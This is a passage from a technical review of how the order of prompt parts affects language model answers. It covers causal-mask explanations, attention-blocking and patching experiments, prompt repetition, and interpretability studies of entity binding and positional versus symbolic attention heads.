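Ok and Lee favour the causal mask as the explanation. Suppose the passage is "The museum closes at six on weekdays and at nine on Saturdays", the question asks when the museum closes on Saturdays, and the options are A six, B seven, C eight and D nine. The table shows which blocks each part of the prompt can draw on.

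| Part of the prompt | Passage first | Passage last |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Passage | Question, options, passage |
| Question | Passage, question | Question |
| Options | Passage, question, options | Question, options |
| Final token | Everything | Everything |

When the passage comes first, the model can compare option D with it as soon as it reaches the option. The vector for "nine" can encode the match with the Saturday closing time, so at the final token the model only has to find the option with the match.

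With the passage last, the model computes the option vectors from the question and options alone:

option vectors = f(question, options).

If the passage instead gave six as the Saturday closing time, the correct answer would change from D to A, but every number in the option vectors would stay the same. Adding layers doesn't help, because the mask applies in every layer. Later tokens can attend to the option vectors but can't change them.

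The final token can still attend to both the options and the passage. Ok and Lee accept that an ideal model could make up for the missing information at that token. They argue that real models struggle because they have to compare the evidence with all the options in a single step, using option vectors that contain no information about the passage.

This description leaves out an advantage of putting the passage last, which is that the passage tokens can attend to the question and options. When the model reaches "nine on Saturdays", it can record that these words answer the question and match D. The closing instruction also consists of several tokens, each of which can draw on everything before it, so the model can make the comparison before the final token.

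The causal mask prevents the options from attending to the passage when the passage comes last, and prevents the passage from attending to the question or options when it comes first. This explains why the two orders can give different results, but not why putting the passage first works better.

### Models that read in both directions

If the mask causes the gap, the gap should disappear in models whose earlier tokens can use information from later ones. The table gives the average results for several kinds of model.

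| Models | Can earlier text draw on later text? | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 ordinary language models | No | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.7 points |
| FalconMamba 7B, two versions | No | 73.1% | 54.6% | 18.5 points |
| Flan-T5, four sizes | Yes | 68.0% | 65.7% | 2.3 points |
| Dream 7B, two versions | Yes, within a block | 78.6% | 78.0% | 0.5 points |
| BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, two sizes each | Yes | 21.7% | 21.7% | −0.02 points |

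The last row doesn't support the explanation, although Ok and Lee present it as evidence. With four options, 21.7% is no better than guessing, and a model that can't do the task will score about the same in any order.

Flan-T5 is more informative because it can do the task. It has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a separate decoder, which writes the answer. FalconMamba has no attention. It reads from left to right and compresses what it has read into an internal state, so its earlier states can't contain later text either. It has a large gap. Dream, a diffusion model that produces text by gradually filling in blanks, has almost no gap.

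This pattern fits the explanation well, but Flan-T5 and Dream were also trained differently from the other models, which may have made them less sensitive to order. A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same data, identical except that only one has the causal mask.

Order can also affect models that have no causal mask. In *Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?*, Mao, Middleton and Niranjan (2023) trained RoBERTa, which has no such mask, on small sets of labelled examples with the instruction words in different places. With 16 examples per label, accuracy on an entailment task differed by 17.8 points between the best and worst of 45 arrangements. Comparing the extremes of so many arrangements exaggerates the effect, and some of the arrangements were ungrammatical.

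### How much of the passage gets through

Ok and Lee describe the passage as "invisible to options" when it comes last, which is literally true of the option vectors. When they removed the passage, the 21 models scored about the same as they did with the passage last, so they seemed to gain almost nothing from it in that position.

Their other experiments show that this doesn't hold in general. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the same four datasets, and ten open models on SQuAD, where a model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. The last column shows how much of the passage's benefit remained when the passage came last.

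| Test | Passage first | Passage last | No passage | Benefit that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, multiple choice (accuracy) | 87.4% | 75.5% | 66.4% | 43% |
| Ten open models, SQuAD (word overlap, out of 100) | 61.2 | 49.5 | 17.3 | 73% |

When the question came first, the SQuAD models kept most of the benefit, perhaps because they could look for the answer while reading the passage. They still lost 11.7 points, and options lacking access to the passage can't explain this loss because the prompt has no options. Ok and Lee suggest that the question's vectors cause the same problem here. In a similar test with four irrelevant passages added, the gap was 15.1 points.

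### Blocking, patching and repeating

Comparisons between different models can't isolate the effect of the mask, so Ok and Lee also ran a test within the same model. In passage-first prompts, they blocked attention from the option tokens to the passage tokens and left all other attention unchanged. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.

They then tried to improve accuracy in the passage-last order with activation patching. They ran each question in both orders and replaced the option vectors in the middle and later layers of the passage-last run with those from the passage-first run. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points, from 54.5% to 60.5%. Repeating the options after the passage, so that the second copy could attend to it, raised accuracy by 8.2 points, to 62.8%.

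Patching recovered only about 40% of the gap and repetition about 56%. Blocking was meant to reproduce the loss of access caused by moving the passage, but it did almost twice as much damage as the move. Averaging the models' results by family shows where the extra damage came from.

| Family | Loss from moving the passage | Loss from blocking | Change from patching | Gain from repeating the options |
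|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (6 models) | 13.1 points | 12.6 points | −1.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Qwen (11 models) | 15.7 points | 40.1 points | +9.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Gemma 2 (4 models) | 14.4 points | 11.5 points | +7.5 points | 11.2 points |

(The main text of the study gives similar losses from blocking for all three families, between 25 and 28 points, but its results for individual models don't support those figures.)

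In Llama and Gemma, blocking lowered accuracy about as much as moving the passage did, as the explanation predicts. It seems to have disrupted the Qwen models more generally. Qwen2.5-3B answered 97.8% of SciQ questions correctly with the passage first and 93.3% with it last, but only 24.5% after blocking. Most of these questions don't require the passage, so hiding it from the options shouldn't alone reduce the model to guessing. The researchers could have checked for general disruption by blocking the same amount of attention to some other part of the prompt.

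Patching produced the reverse pattern, with a clear gain in Qwen and none on average in Llama. Gemma is therefore the only family in which both interventions worked as predicted, though patching made one of its four models worse. Option vectors from the passage-first run may already encode which option is right, so the gains could come from transferring that answer rather than from restoring the model's ability to compare options with the passage.

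Repetition helped all 21 models, with similar gains across the families. It doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, though, because the second copy of the options is also closer to the answer.

### Reasoning before the answer

A chain of thought should help for the same reason repetition does. The model writes its reasoning after the full prompt, so each new token can draw on both the options and the passage. When Ok and Lee asked the 21 models to think step by step, the gap fell from 14.72 points to 7.47.

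| | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 open models, immediate answer | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.7 points |
| 21 open models, chain of thought | 58.1% | 50.6% | 7.5 points |
| Gemini, immediate answer | 87.4% | 75.5% | 11.8 points |
| Gemini, chain of thought | 92.9% | 90.9% | 2.0 points |

For the open models, the gap halved because accuracy fell by 11 points in the better order and only 4 in the worse one. The researchers warn that the two scoring methods are not directly comparable, because they took the chain-of-thought answers from the generated text. Any change that moves accuracy closer to the level of guessing will also shrink the gap. As a share of the better order's lead over guessing, the gap fell only from 33% to 23%.

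The Gemini result is better evidence. The researchers took all its answers from generated text, and accuracy on prompts with the passage last rose by 15 points. This fits the idea that reasoning gives the model another chance to compare the options with the passage. However, Google doesn't publish Gemini's internal states, so nobody outside the company can check whether that is how the gap closed.

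### A question far from the answer

Passage first may work better because it puts the question and options near the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The model may make less use of them when they are farther away, which would also explain why repeating the options helped.

Moving the passage after the options lowered the score by 22.4 points when the correct answer was A, 20.5 when it was B, 19.2 when it was C and 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is closest to the passage, but the mask hides the passage from all four options. The smaller loss at D could be due to this closeness or to the model preferring the last option when it is unsure.

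Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, studied how the distance between question and answer affects vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An image takes up hundreds of tokens, so a question placed before it is far from the answer. On NaturalBench, which counts a group of related questions as correct only if the model gets them all right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% with the image first and 27.0% with the question first.

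They then blocked attention from the answer position to different parts of the prompt. With the question last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and blocking the image had no effect. With the question first, blocking the question had almost no effect, but blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Blocking an equal number of random text tokens changed accuracy by less than a point in either order.

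Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model uses very little information from the question at the answer position when the question comes before the image. Their blocking test used 250 pairs on which the two orders differed by only 1.2 points before any blocking, so it is better evidence that order changes what information the model uses than that this change explains the gap. Information from the question could still reach the answer position indirectly, through the image tokens.

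Repeating the question after the image raised the NaturalBench score to 35.0%, about the same as with the image first. As with the repeated options, the second copy can attend to the image and is also next to the answer, so the result doesn't show whether the question-first order scored lower because of the causal mask or because the question was farther from the answer.

Another model in the study, Gemma-3-27B, is hard to reconcile with the mask explanation because it scored about the same in both orders, 23.2% with the question first and 22.6% with the image first. Its image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, but a question placed before the image still can't attend to the image. If that were enough to cause the gap, Gemma should have had one too. Gemma was also the largest model in the study, so its size may have helped it avoid the gap.

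The same study offers some support for the unfamiliar-format explanation. When the researchers repeated both the image and the question, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.4% if the image came first in each pair and 35.4% if the question did. The question is further from the answer in the second arrangement, but adding another copy of the question at the end didn't help. Abhinandan and colleagues attribute the difference to training, in which the image usually came first.

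Changing a model's weights can also remove most of the gap while leaving the mask in place. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, briefly trained a model on each test item so that its question-first answer moved towards its own image-first answer. With the question first, InternVL2-8B's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 35.5% to 61.5%, close to its original 61.6% with the image first, so the mask doesn't make the error inevitable. But the training for each item used the model's image-first answer to that item, and the researchers reset the weights before the next one, so the model may not have learned to handle question-first prompts in general.

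### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating the prompt could also remedy the effect of the mask without requiring knowledge of which order is better, because every part of the second copy can attend to every part of the first. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

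When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. The significance threshold was a lenient 10%, but chance would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

Repeating the prompt produced larger gains when the options came before the question than when they came after it. In that order, only the second copy of the options can draw on the question. These prompts contain no long passage, so the causal mask explains this result better than distance does. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition produced only five significant gains and one loss in 28 tests. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this because models often begin their reasoning by restating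 the prompt.

Repetition doesn't always help much. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that it raised Qwen2.5-3B's average on seven benchmarks only from 66.9% to 68.5%, and lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3%.

The effect of repetition also depends on which part of the prompt is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on three reading datasets, putting the passage first and repeating only the question, up to five times. It found no significant gain. The mask explanation predicts little benefit from this, because tokens in the first copy of the question can already attend to the whole passage.

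They also put the question both before and after the passage, so that the passage tokens could attend to it. Accuracy was about the same as with the question only after the passage. Reading the passage without knowing the question therefore seems to do little harm to these models' accuracy, which may partly explain why putting the passage first works better. On one of the three datasets, though, the models already scored at least 90%, which left little room for improvement.

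## Order swaps combined with a look inside the model

An order probe measures only a model's answers, so it can't show whether the model processed two orderings the same way or, if not, where the processing diverged. Researchers with access to the model's internal states can investigate both questions by comparing the states that the two orderings produce. They can also copy or edit part of a state to see whether the answer changes, as Ok and Lee did with the vectors of answer options and Wong and colleagues did with the link between options and letters.

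### Do accurate models ignore the order of the rules?

*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) compared internal states on chains of functions. In one problem, the model is given the rules F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and has to find G(F(3)). It needs to go from 3 to 7 and then from 7 to −2, and can ignore the other two rules. Shuffling the rules doesn't change the problem, because they describe no events and contain no pronouns.

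Tao tested 16 open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of 100 problems. Every problem in a set appeared in the same 50 orders, so a given order always put the corresponding rules in the same places. In each layer, Tao averaged the model's vectors over all the prompt's tokens, before the model began to answer, to get one vector per prompt. Representation invariance would require a problem to have the same vector in all 50 orders.

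To measure how far the models were from this, Tao grouped the vectors by order and calculated a permutation signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = variance between the centres of the order groups / average variance within the groups.

Suppose there are two orders and two problems, and each vector is a single number. The problems have the values −0.5 and 0.5 under one order, and 1.5 and 2.5 under the other. The centres of these two groups are 0 and 2, each 1 away from the overall centre, so the variance between centres is (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. Each value is 0.5 away from its group's centre, so the variance within groups is 0.5² = 0.25, and the ratio is 1/0.25 = 4. If order had no effect on the vectors, the centres would coincide and the ratio would be zero.

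Tao averaged this ratio over each model's layers and compared it with the model's accuracy across all 50 orders. The last column of the table is adjusted for the number of parameters.

| Rules needed | Irrelevant rules | Rank correlation of ratio and accuracy | Adjusted for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

More accurate models separated the orders more distinctly in all three sets. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since a model that reasons well does not need to remember which rule came first. The adjusted figure for three-rule problems is not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Tao suggests that most models did badly on these problems, so small differences in accuracy could have changed the ranking.

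The finding is a correlation on artificial problems, and seven of the 16 models are versions of Qwen2.5, so the models are not independent. Tao also cautions that the ratio may reflect superficial features of position. For example, each order of the rules produces a particular sequence of the letters F and G. A vector that recorded only this sequence would separate most of the 50 orders without containing any information about which rule leads to which. Comparing only orders with the same sequence of letters would remove this cue.

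The ratio can also rise without the orders moving apart. In the example with two problems, if the variance within each group fell to 0.125, the ratio would double to 8 with the centres still at 0 and 2. The accurate models may therefore differ in how they represent the numbers in a problem rather than how they represent order.

Tao also reports accuracy but no flip rate, so the results don't show directly how often each model's answers changed with the order.

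To find out whether accurate models use the information about order, a researcher would have to edit that information and see whether accuracy falls. Tao leaves this to future work, but others have made such edits with simpler prompts.

### Swapped names in GPT-2

The classic example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right name is Mary, because John is the one giving, and it is still Mary if the first clause says "John and Mary" instead.

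GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences. Reordering the prompt would therefore probably change few of its answers, and it would not show how the model picks the name.

Wang and colleagues traced the answer through 26 attention heads, each of which computes its own set of weights over the earlier tokens. In the sentence about Mary and John, some heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" or to the token just after it, and record where the name appeared before. At the final word, "to", a second group of heads reads this record and causes a third group to attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The third group copies the name it attends to into the answer.

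The record could contain two kinds of signal. A position signal would mark the place of the earlier "John", so the copying heads would avoid whichever name is there. An identity signal would mark the name itself, so they would avoid "John" wherever it appears. In an ordinary run, both signals favour Mary. To separate them, Wang and colleagues copied internal states from other sentences that reversed some of the signals. The table illustrates this with four sentences. In each row, the states go into a run on the original sentence, in which Mary comes first and John gives the drink.

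| Sentence that supplies the states | Position signal | Favours | Identity signal | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, John gives | Avoid the second name | Mary | Avoid "John" | Mary |
| John and Mary, John gives | Avoid the first name | John | Avoid "John" | Mary |
| John and Mary, Mary gives | Avoid the second name | Mary | Avoid "Mary" | John |
| Mary and John, Mary gives | Avoid the first name | John | Avoid "Mary" | John |

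The second row, the plain name swap, preserves the correct answer and the identity signal but reverses the position signal, so any damage from copying its states must come from the reversed position signal.

Both signals mattered, but position had the larger effect. Together they explained the entire average difference between the copying heads' attention to the right name and to the wrong one. The heads at the second "John" contributed almost only the position signal. Replacing their output with output from sentences with an altered position signal reduced the model's preference for the right name at least 88% as much as disrupting the next group of heads did. When the replacement output came from sentences with different names in the same places, the figure was below 8%.

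GPT-2 small thus relies heavily on the order of the names to reach an answer that doesn't depend on that order. This makes Tao's result less surprising. A model can need information about order to give the same answer in every order, because it has to keep track of where things are.

The account of the heads also predicts a weakness. If the model finds the giver by looking for a repeated name, repeating the other name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated John's name. Swapping the names in the original sentence would not have revealed this weakness, although the researchers accept that someone could have found it without studying the heads.

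### Linking a person to a fact

Many questions require a model to track which attribute belongs to which person, which researchers call binding. For example, a prompt might state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and ask for Bob's city. The model has to link Bob to Thailand rather than France.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models do this by adding a label, called a binding ID, to the vectors of each linked pair. Alice and France would share one label, and Bob and Thailand would share another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the country with Bob's label.

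Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the model links the two people to their countries by position. They kept the stored vectors for the people but changed the positional encoding so that the vectors appeared to trade places. If the model used position, its answers should have switched, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries in the same way had a small, gradual effect, which favoured whichever country appeared later, regardless of whose it was. Feng and Steinhardt therefore treat this effect as a position bias and not as part of how the model binds people to countries.

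They then exchanged the labels themselves. They calculated the average difference between the second label and the first across 500 examples. Adding this difference to one vector and subtracting it from the other should exchange the two labels without changing the words. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, then gave the answer the text supports. The results are corrected for the model's tendency to favour one place.

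| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy close to zero means that the model consistently linked each person to the other person's country, since a confused model would have been right about half the time. Exchanging both sets of labels restored the original links, so accuracy recovered. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

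Labels of this kind would explain how a model can have answer invariance without representation invariance. The labels depend on which pair comes first, so if the prompt starts with Bob, Bob and Thailand get the first label and Alice and France get the second. All four vectors change, but each person still shares a label with the right country, so the answer stays the same.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the part of the vectors that records this order. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They found a direction in the vectors for the boxes along which the values increased from the first box in the list to the last. They call the information this direction encodes an ordering ID.

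They then asked about Box Z and moved its vector along this direction. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Three steps gave "map" again instead of the next object, "coat", but four, five and six steps gave the expected objects.

An ordering ID is different from a token's position in the prompt. If a prompt starts with extra words such as "I will find out that", every box moves to a later position, but the first box is still first. Dai and colleagues found that values along the direction were closely related to the order of the boxes and almost unrelated to the length of the added text. The pattern remained when they rewrote the text so that it no longer put the objects in the boxes. The direction therefore mainly records order of mention, which the model can use to link things but which is present even when the text doesn't link them.

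### When a person has several facts

A single ordering ID isn't enough if a text gives several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied such texts with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. One example gives Sean's birthplace and home, then Jose's.

| | First relation: birthplace | Second relation: home |
|---|---|---|
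| First person: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

The models' vectors for the cities formed a similar grid, with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. Editing a vector along the second direction lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Equally strong changes in random directions had little or no effect on accuracy.

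Dai and colleagues then shuffled the facts about the second and third people in each text but left the first person's facts in place. For instance, the text might mention Jose's home before his birthplace. If the grid recorded only the order within each description, Berlin would move to the first column. If it recorded the order in which the text first introduced the relations, Berlin would stay in the second, because Sean's birthplace still came before his home.

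The results favour the second possibility. A formula fitted to the vectors from shuffled texts also predicted the rows and columns in the original texts, and vice versa. The R² was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Individual vectors still moved somewhat.

Whether the representation stays the same can therefore depend on what is moved. Changing the order of Jose's facts left the grid mostly unchanged, but introducing Jose before Sean should swap their rows. A measure such as Tao's, which combines many kinds of reordering into one number, can't show this difference.

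### One edit, several possible answers

Ordering IDs suggest that a model finds a fact by its place in a list, but the model could also use the words themselves. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed an edit that leads the model to a different answer depending on which it uses.

In their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Ann is second in the list and the question is what she loves. The researchers copy the internal state at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, into the run on the first prompt. The model's answer then depends on what the copied state contains.

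It might contain a position, in this case the second pair. It might instead contain the name Ann, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism, or a pointer to a particular food, which they call the reflexive mechanism. The table shows what each would produce in the first prompt, for two versions of the second prompt. One version changes only the order of the pairs, so Ann still loves ale. The other, which the researchers used, also changes who loves what, so Ann loves pie.

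| What the copied state contains | Answer if Ann still loves ale | Answer if Ann loves pie |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the second pair | Jam | Jam |
| The name Ann | Ale | Ale |
| A pointer to Ann's food | Ale | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea | Tea |

Reordering the prompt without changing its content can separate position from the other two mechanisms, but not those two from each other, because Ann and ale stay together. To separate those two, the researchers also had to change the content.

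Tests on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed that all three mechanisms operated together. In a list of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the others came from groups near the right position. The model seemed to represent position only roughly there, and the other two mechanisms made the choice of group more precise.

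A formula combining the three mechanisms predicted the model's probabilities after such edits with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

The causal mask helps explain why a model would need a pointer. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector for "Tim" can't include information about tea. So a model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name whose vector contains information about tea. Consistent with this, the models relied more on the pointer when the answer came early in its group and more on the lexical mechanism when it came late.

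The researchers tested whether the copied state contained a pointer or the answer itself, "pie". They changed Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which does not appear in the first. If the state had contained the answer, copying it would have made the model answer "cod", but it did not. Copying the state from one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could name a food that was missing from the prompt.

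These results also limit what we can conclude from order probes with short lists. Feng and Steinhardt worked with two or three pairs, where position is reliable. In a longer list, moving a fact from the start to the middle may change how the model finds it, even if the answer stays correct.

### Swapping objects in an image

The same technique works with pictures. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text. Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the model has to complete a caption that already mentions the red square. The correct continuation is the blue circle, even if the objects swap sides.

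The researchers ran the model on the image with the sides exchanged and copied the output of individual attention heads into the original run. The copied output should change the answer to "red" if it means "describe the object on the left", and leave the answer unchanged if it means "describe the blue circle". Heads that shifted the answer towards "red" were mainly in layers 18 to 21. A second test, which replaced the blue circle with another object in the same place, identified heads in layers 21 to 27 that carried the object's features. The model apparently determines the object's position before it retrieves the object's features.

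In a further test with four objects, Assouel and colleagues swapped the position information of two objects in the model's later layers. The model then named the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair.

### Positional and symbolic attention heads

The studies of names and images used particular prompts to find heads that carry information about position. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) gives a general definition based on reordering. A head scores each earlier token and converts the scores into attention weights. The head is positional on a given input if the scores stay in the same places when the tokens move, and symbolic if the scores move with the tokens.

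Suppose a head attends to "red blue green" with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows what happens when the order changes to "green red blue".

| Place | Original token | Original weight | New token | Weight if positional | Weight if symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 0.7 | green | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | blue | 0.2 | red | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | green | 0.1 | blue | 0.1 | 0.2 |

To state this exactly, let s(t, j) be the score of token t in place j. For all tokens t and t′ and all places j and j′,

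positional: s(t, j) = s(t′, j)

symbolic: s(t, j) = s(t, j′).

A head that satisfies both conditions gives every token the same score at every position, so its attention is uniform. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head that nearly satisfies both has nearly uniform attention.

Few attention heads are purely positional or purely symbolic, so the researchers scored each head on both properties. They divided lists of 256 people and their favourite colours into blocks, swapped two blocks at a time, and measured whether the head's attention stayed in place or followed the blocks. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families. A follow-up study, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), reports that in many of these models, heads in the early layers tend to be positional, while those in deeper layers tend to be symbolic.

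The deeper layers may still depend on the order of the prompt. The definition concerns the vectors that reach a head, which may already contain an ordering ID. A head that attends to the label "second pair" would count as symbolic because it would attend to the vector carrying that label wherever it was moved, even though the label comes from the order of the text. The stored vectors in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment behaved this way, since moving them left the links intact.

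The type of head also seems to affect how well a model handles longer prompts. In the follow-up study, Urrutia and colleagues trained a small 12-layer transformer on two tasks. In one, a number gives the distance to the next item, so "2" means going back two places. In the other, a letter points to an earlier pair that begins with the same letter. The network developed both positional and symbolic heads for the number task but only symbolic ones for the letter task. Existing language models could solve the letter task on much longer sequences than the number task.

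Tao's function chains resemble the letter task, because the 7 in F(3) = 7 leads to G(7) wherever that rule appears. So symbolic heads might be enough to solve them, and the order information in the models' states might be left over from early positional heads. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would not explain why the more accurate models separated the orders more clearly.

### Do the findings extend to the largest models?

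These experiments need access to a model's internal states, which companies don't give outside researchers for their largest commercial models. The largest model in the binding studies had 72 billion parameters, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses GPT-2 small and the two-name task.

Some evidence suggests that larger models use similar mechanisms. Feng and Steinhardt found that exchanging labels became more effective as models grew, in two model families. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of mechanisms in models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. But in a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to the two names as expected. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different binding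 mechanism. Finding a similar mechanism across model sizes on one task is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

Most of the prompts are also artificial. In their 2026 study, Dai and colleagues looked for the grid of people and relations in real documents and found signs of it only where the text resembled their own examples.

Even in a small model, an edit can give a misleading picture of what the model uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. So an edit that leaves the answer unchanged doesn't prove that the edited part is irrelevant. Their full set of 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's preference, but they still found combinations of heads whose removal affected the set and the whole model very differently.

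The experiments that edit names and bindings also measure only the next word after the prompt. A reasoning model can restate the facts in a different order before it answers. Researchers would have to follow the ordering IDs through the written reasoning to find out whether the model still uses the prompt's order or replaces it with its own.

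## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the seven uses of the order probe. Its last column separates experiments that only measured a model's internal states from those that changed them to see whether the answer changed.

| What moved | Did the meaning stay fixed? | What drove the answer | Did researchers test the cause inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about coloured balls | Doubtful, because sentence order can suggest time order | Partly the layout of the worked examples | No |
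| Words or phrases within a sentence | Not in random shuffles; mostly when whole phrases moved | Largely which words appeared, with some effect of order | They measured states but did not change them |
| Premises | Yes for if-then rules, less surely for arithmetic stories | Content, plus an apparent tendency to use rules in the order listed | No |
| Worked examples | Yes, if their sequence carries no information | Content, plus order effects that differ between models | Partly, by changing the position numbers |
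| Answer options | Yes, except for options such as "both A and B" | Content, plus preferences for letters and places | Partly; they traced how models produce the letter, but not the bias |
| Passage, question and options | Yes | What each block can draw on, and perhaps the distance from question to answer | Yes, with results that varied between model families |
| Names, facts and function rules | Yes | Position or order of mention, together with the words | Yes for names and facts, but not for function rules |

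In most of these cases, the answers depended on both content and order. When researchers changed a model's internal states, they also tended to find more than one cause. GPT-2 small, for example, used both the positions of the names and the names themselves. A study that looks only at answers and attributes an order effect to one cause, such as a preference for the letter A, may therefore have found only part of the explanation.

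### Was the content held fixed?

Order matters least to the meaning of if-then rules and function rules, because a program can prove that every ordering has the same answer. Answer options come next, since only a few of them refer to one another. Moving a whole passage keeps every sentence intact, though a phrase such as "the passage above" would have to change. Order matters slightly more for worked examples, because a reader could take their sequence as a sign that the task is changing. Moving phrases within a sentence keeps the facts the same but can shift the emphasis or make the sentence harder to follow. Order matters most for narrated events, because readers use it to work out what happened first. Randomly shuffled words fall outside this ranking, since they often have no clear meaning to preserve.

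A researcher can check whether a reordering preserves meaning by showing people both versions and asking whether one could be true while the other is false. Some pairs should clearly differ in meaning, such as "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", to catch people who treat every pair as equivalent.

Comparing the versions side by side can hide a problem, because people who see the normal version may use it to interpret the other one. Giving each version to a different group as well is safer. Suppose 48 of 50 people say that the blue ball started the chain in the normal version, but only 30 of another 50 say so when the sentences are switched. The switch has then changed the prompt's meaning for many people, and a similar drop in a model's accuracy would not show that the model ignores content. Hobbhahn and Lieberum describe no such check. If they had found this result, they could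 have changed the wording to "The blue ball had hit the red ball" and repeated the check.

In the second method, a difference between the groups doesn't always mean that the content changed, because people may understand both versions the same way and still make more mistakes with one. For formal rules, a proof program is the better way to check whether the content changed, while people's answers are better evidence of difficulty.

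### Is order independence a requirement of reasoning?

Guan and colleagues assert that reasoning requires order independence but don't argue for it at length. The best support for this claim comes from logic. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that independent premises can be reordered without affecting what follows from them. The steps of an argument can't be reordered as freely, because each must come after the steps it depends on. The requirement therefore applies to the information a model receives, not to the working it writes out.

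If a model accepts a conclusion under one order of the premises and rejects it under another, one of the two answers must be wrong, and the content doesn't explain the difference. A calculator that gave 12 for 7 + 5 and 13 for 5 + 7 would not be adding correctly, however often it was right. A person who makes such an error may have forgotten an earlier premise. That explanation seems weaker for a language model, which can attend to every token of the prompt while it writes.

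Guan and colleagues report results that are less dramatic than their claim. The table gives zero-shot F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both false alarms and misses.

| Task | GPT-4o, original order | GPT-4o, shuffled | GPT-4o mini, original order | GPT-4o mini, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Which of two answers would people prefer? | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
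| Which passage best answers a query? | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Medical questions (MedMCQA) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

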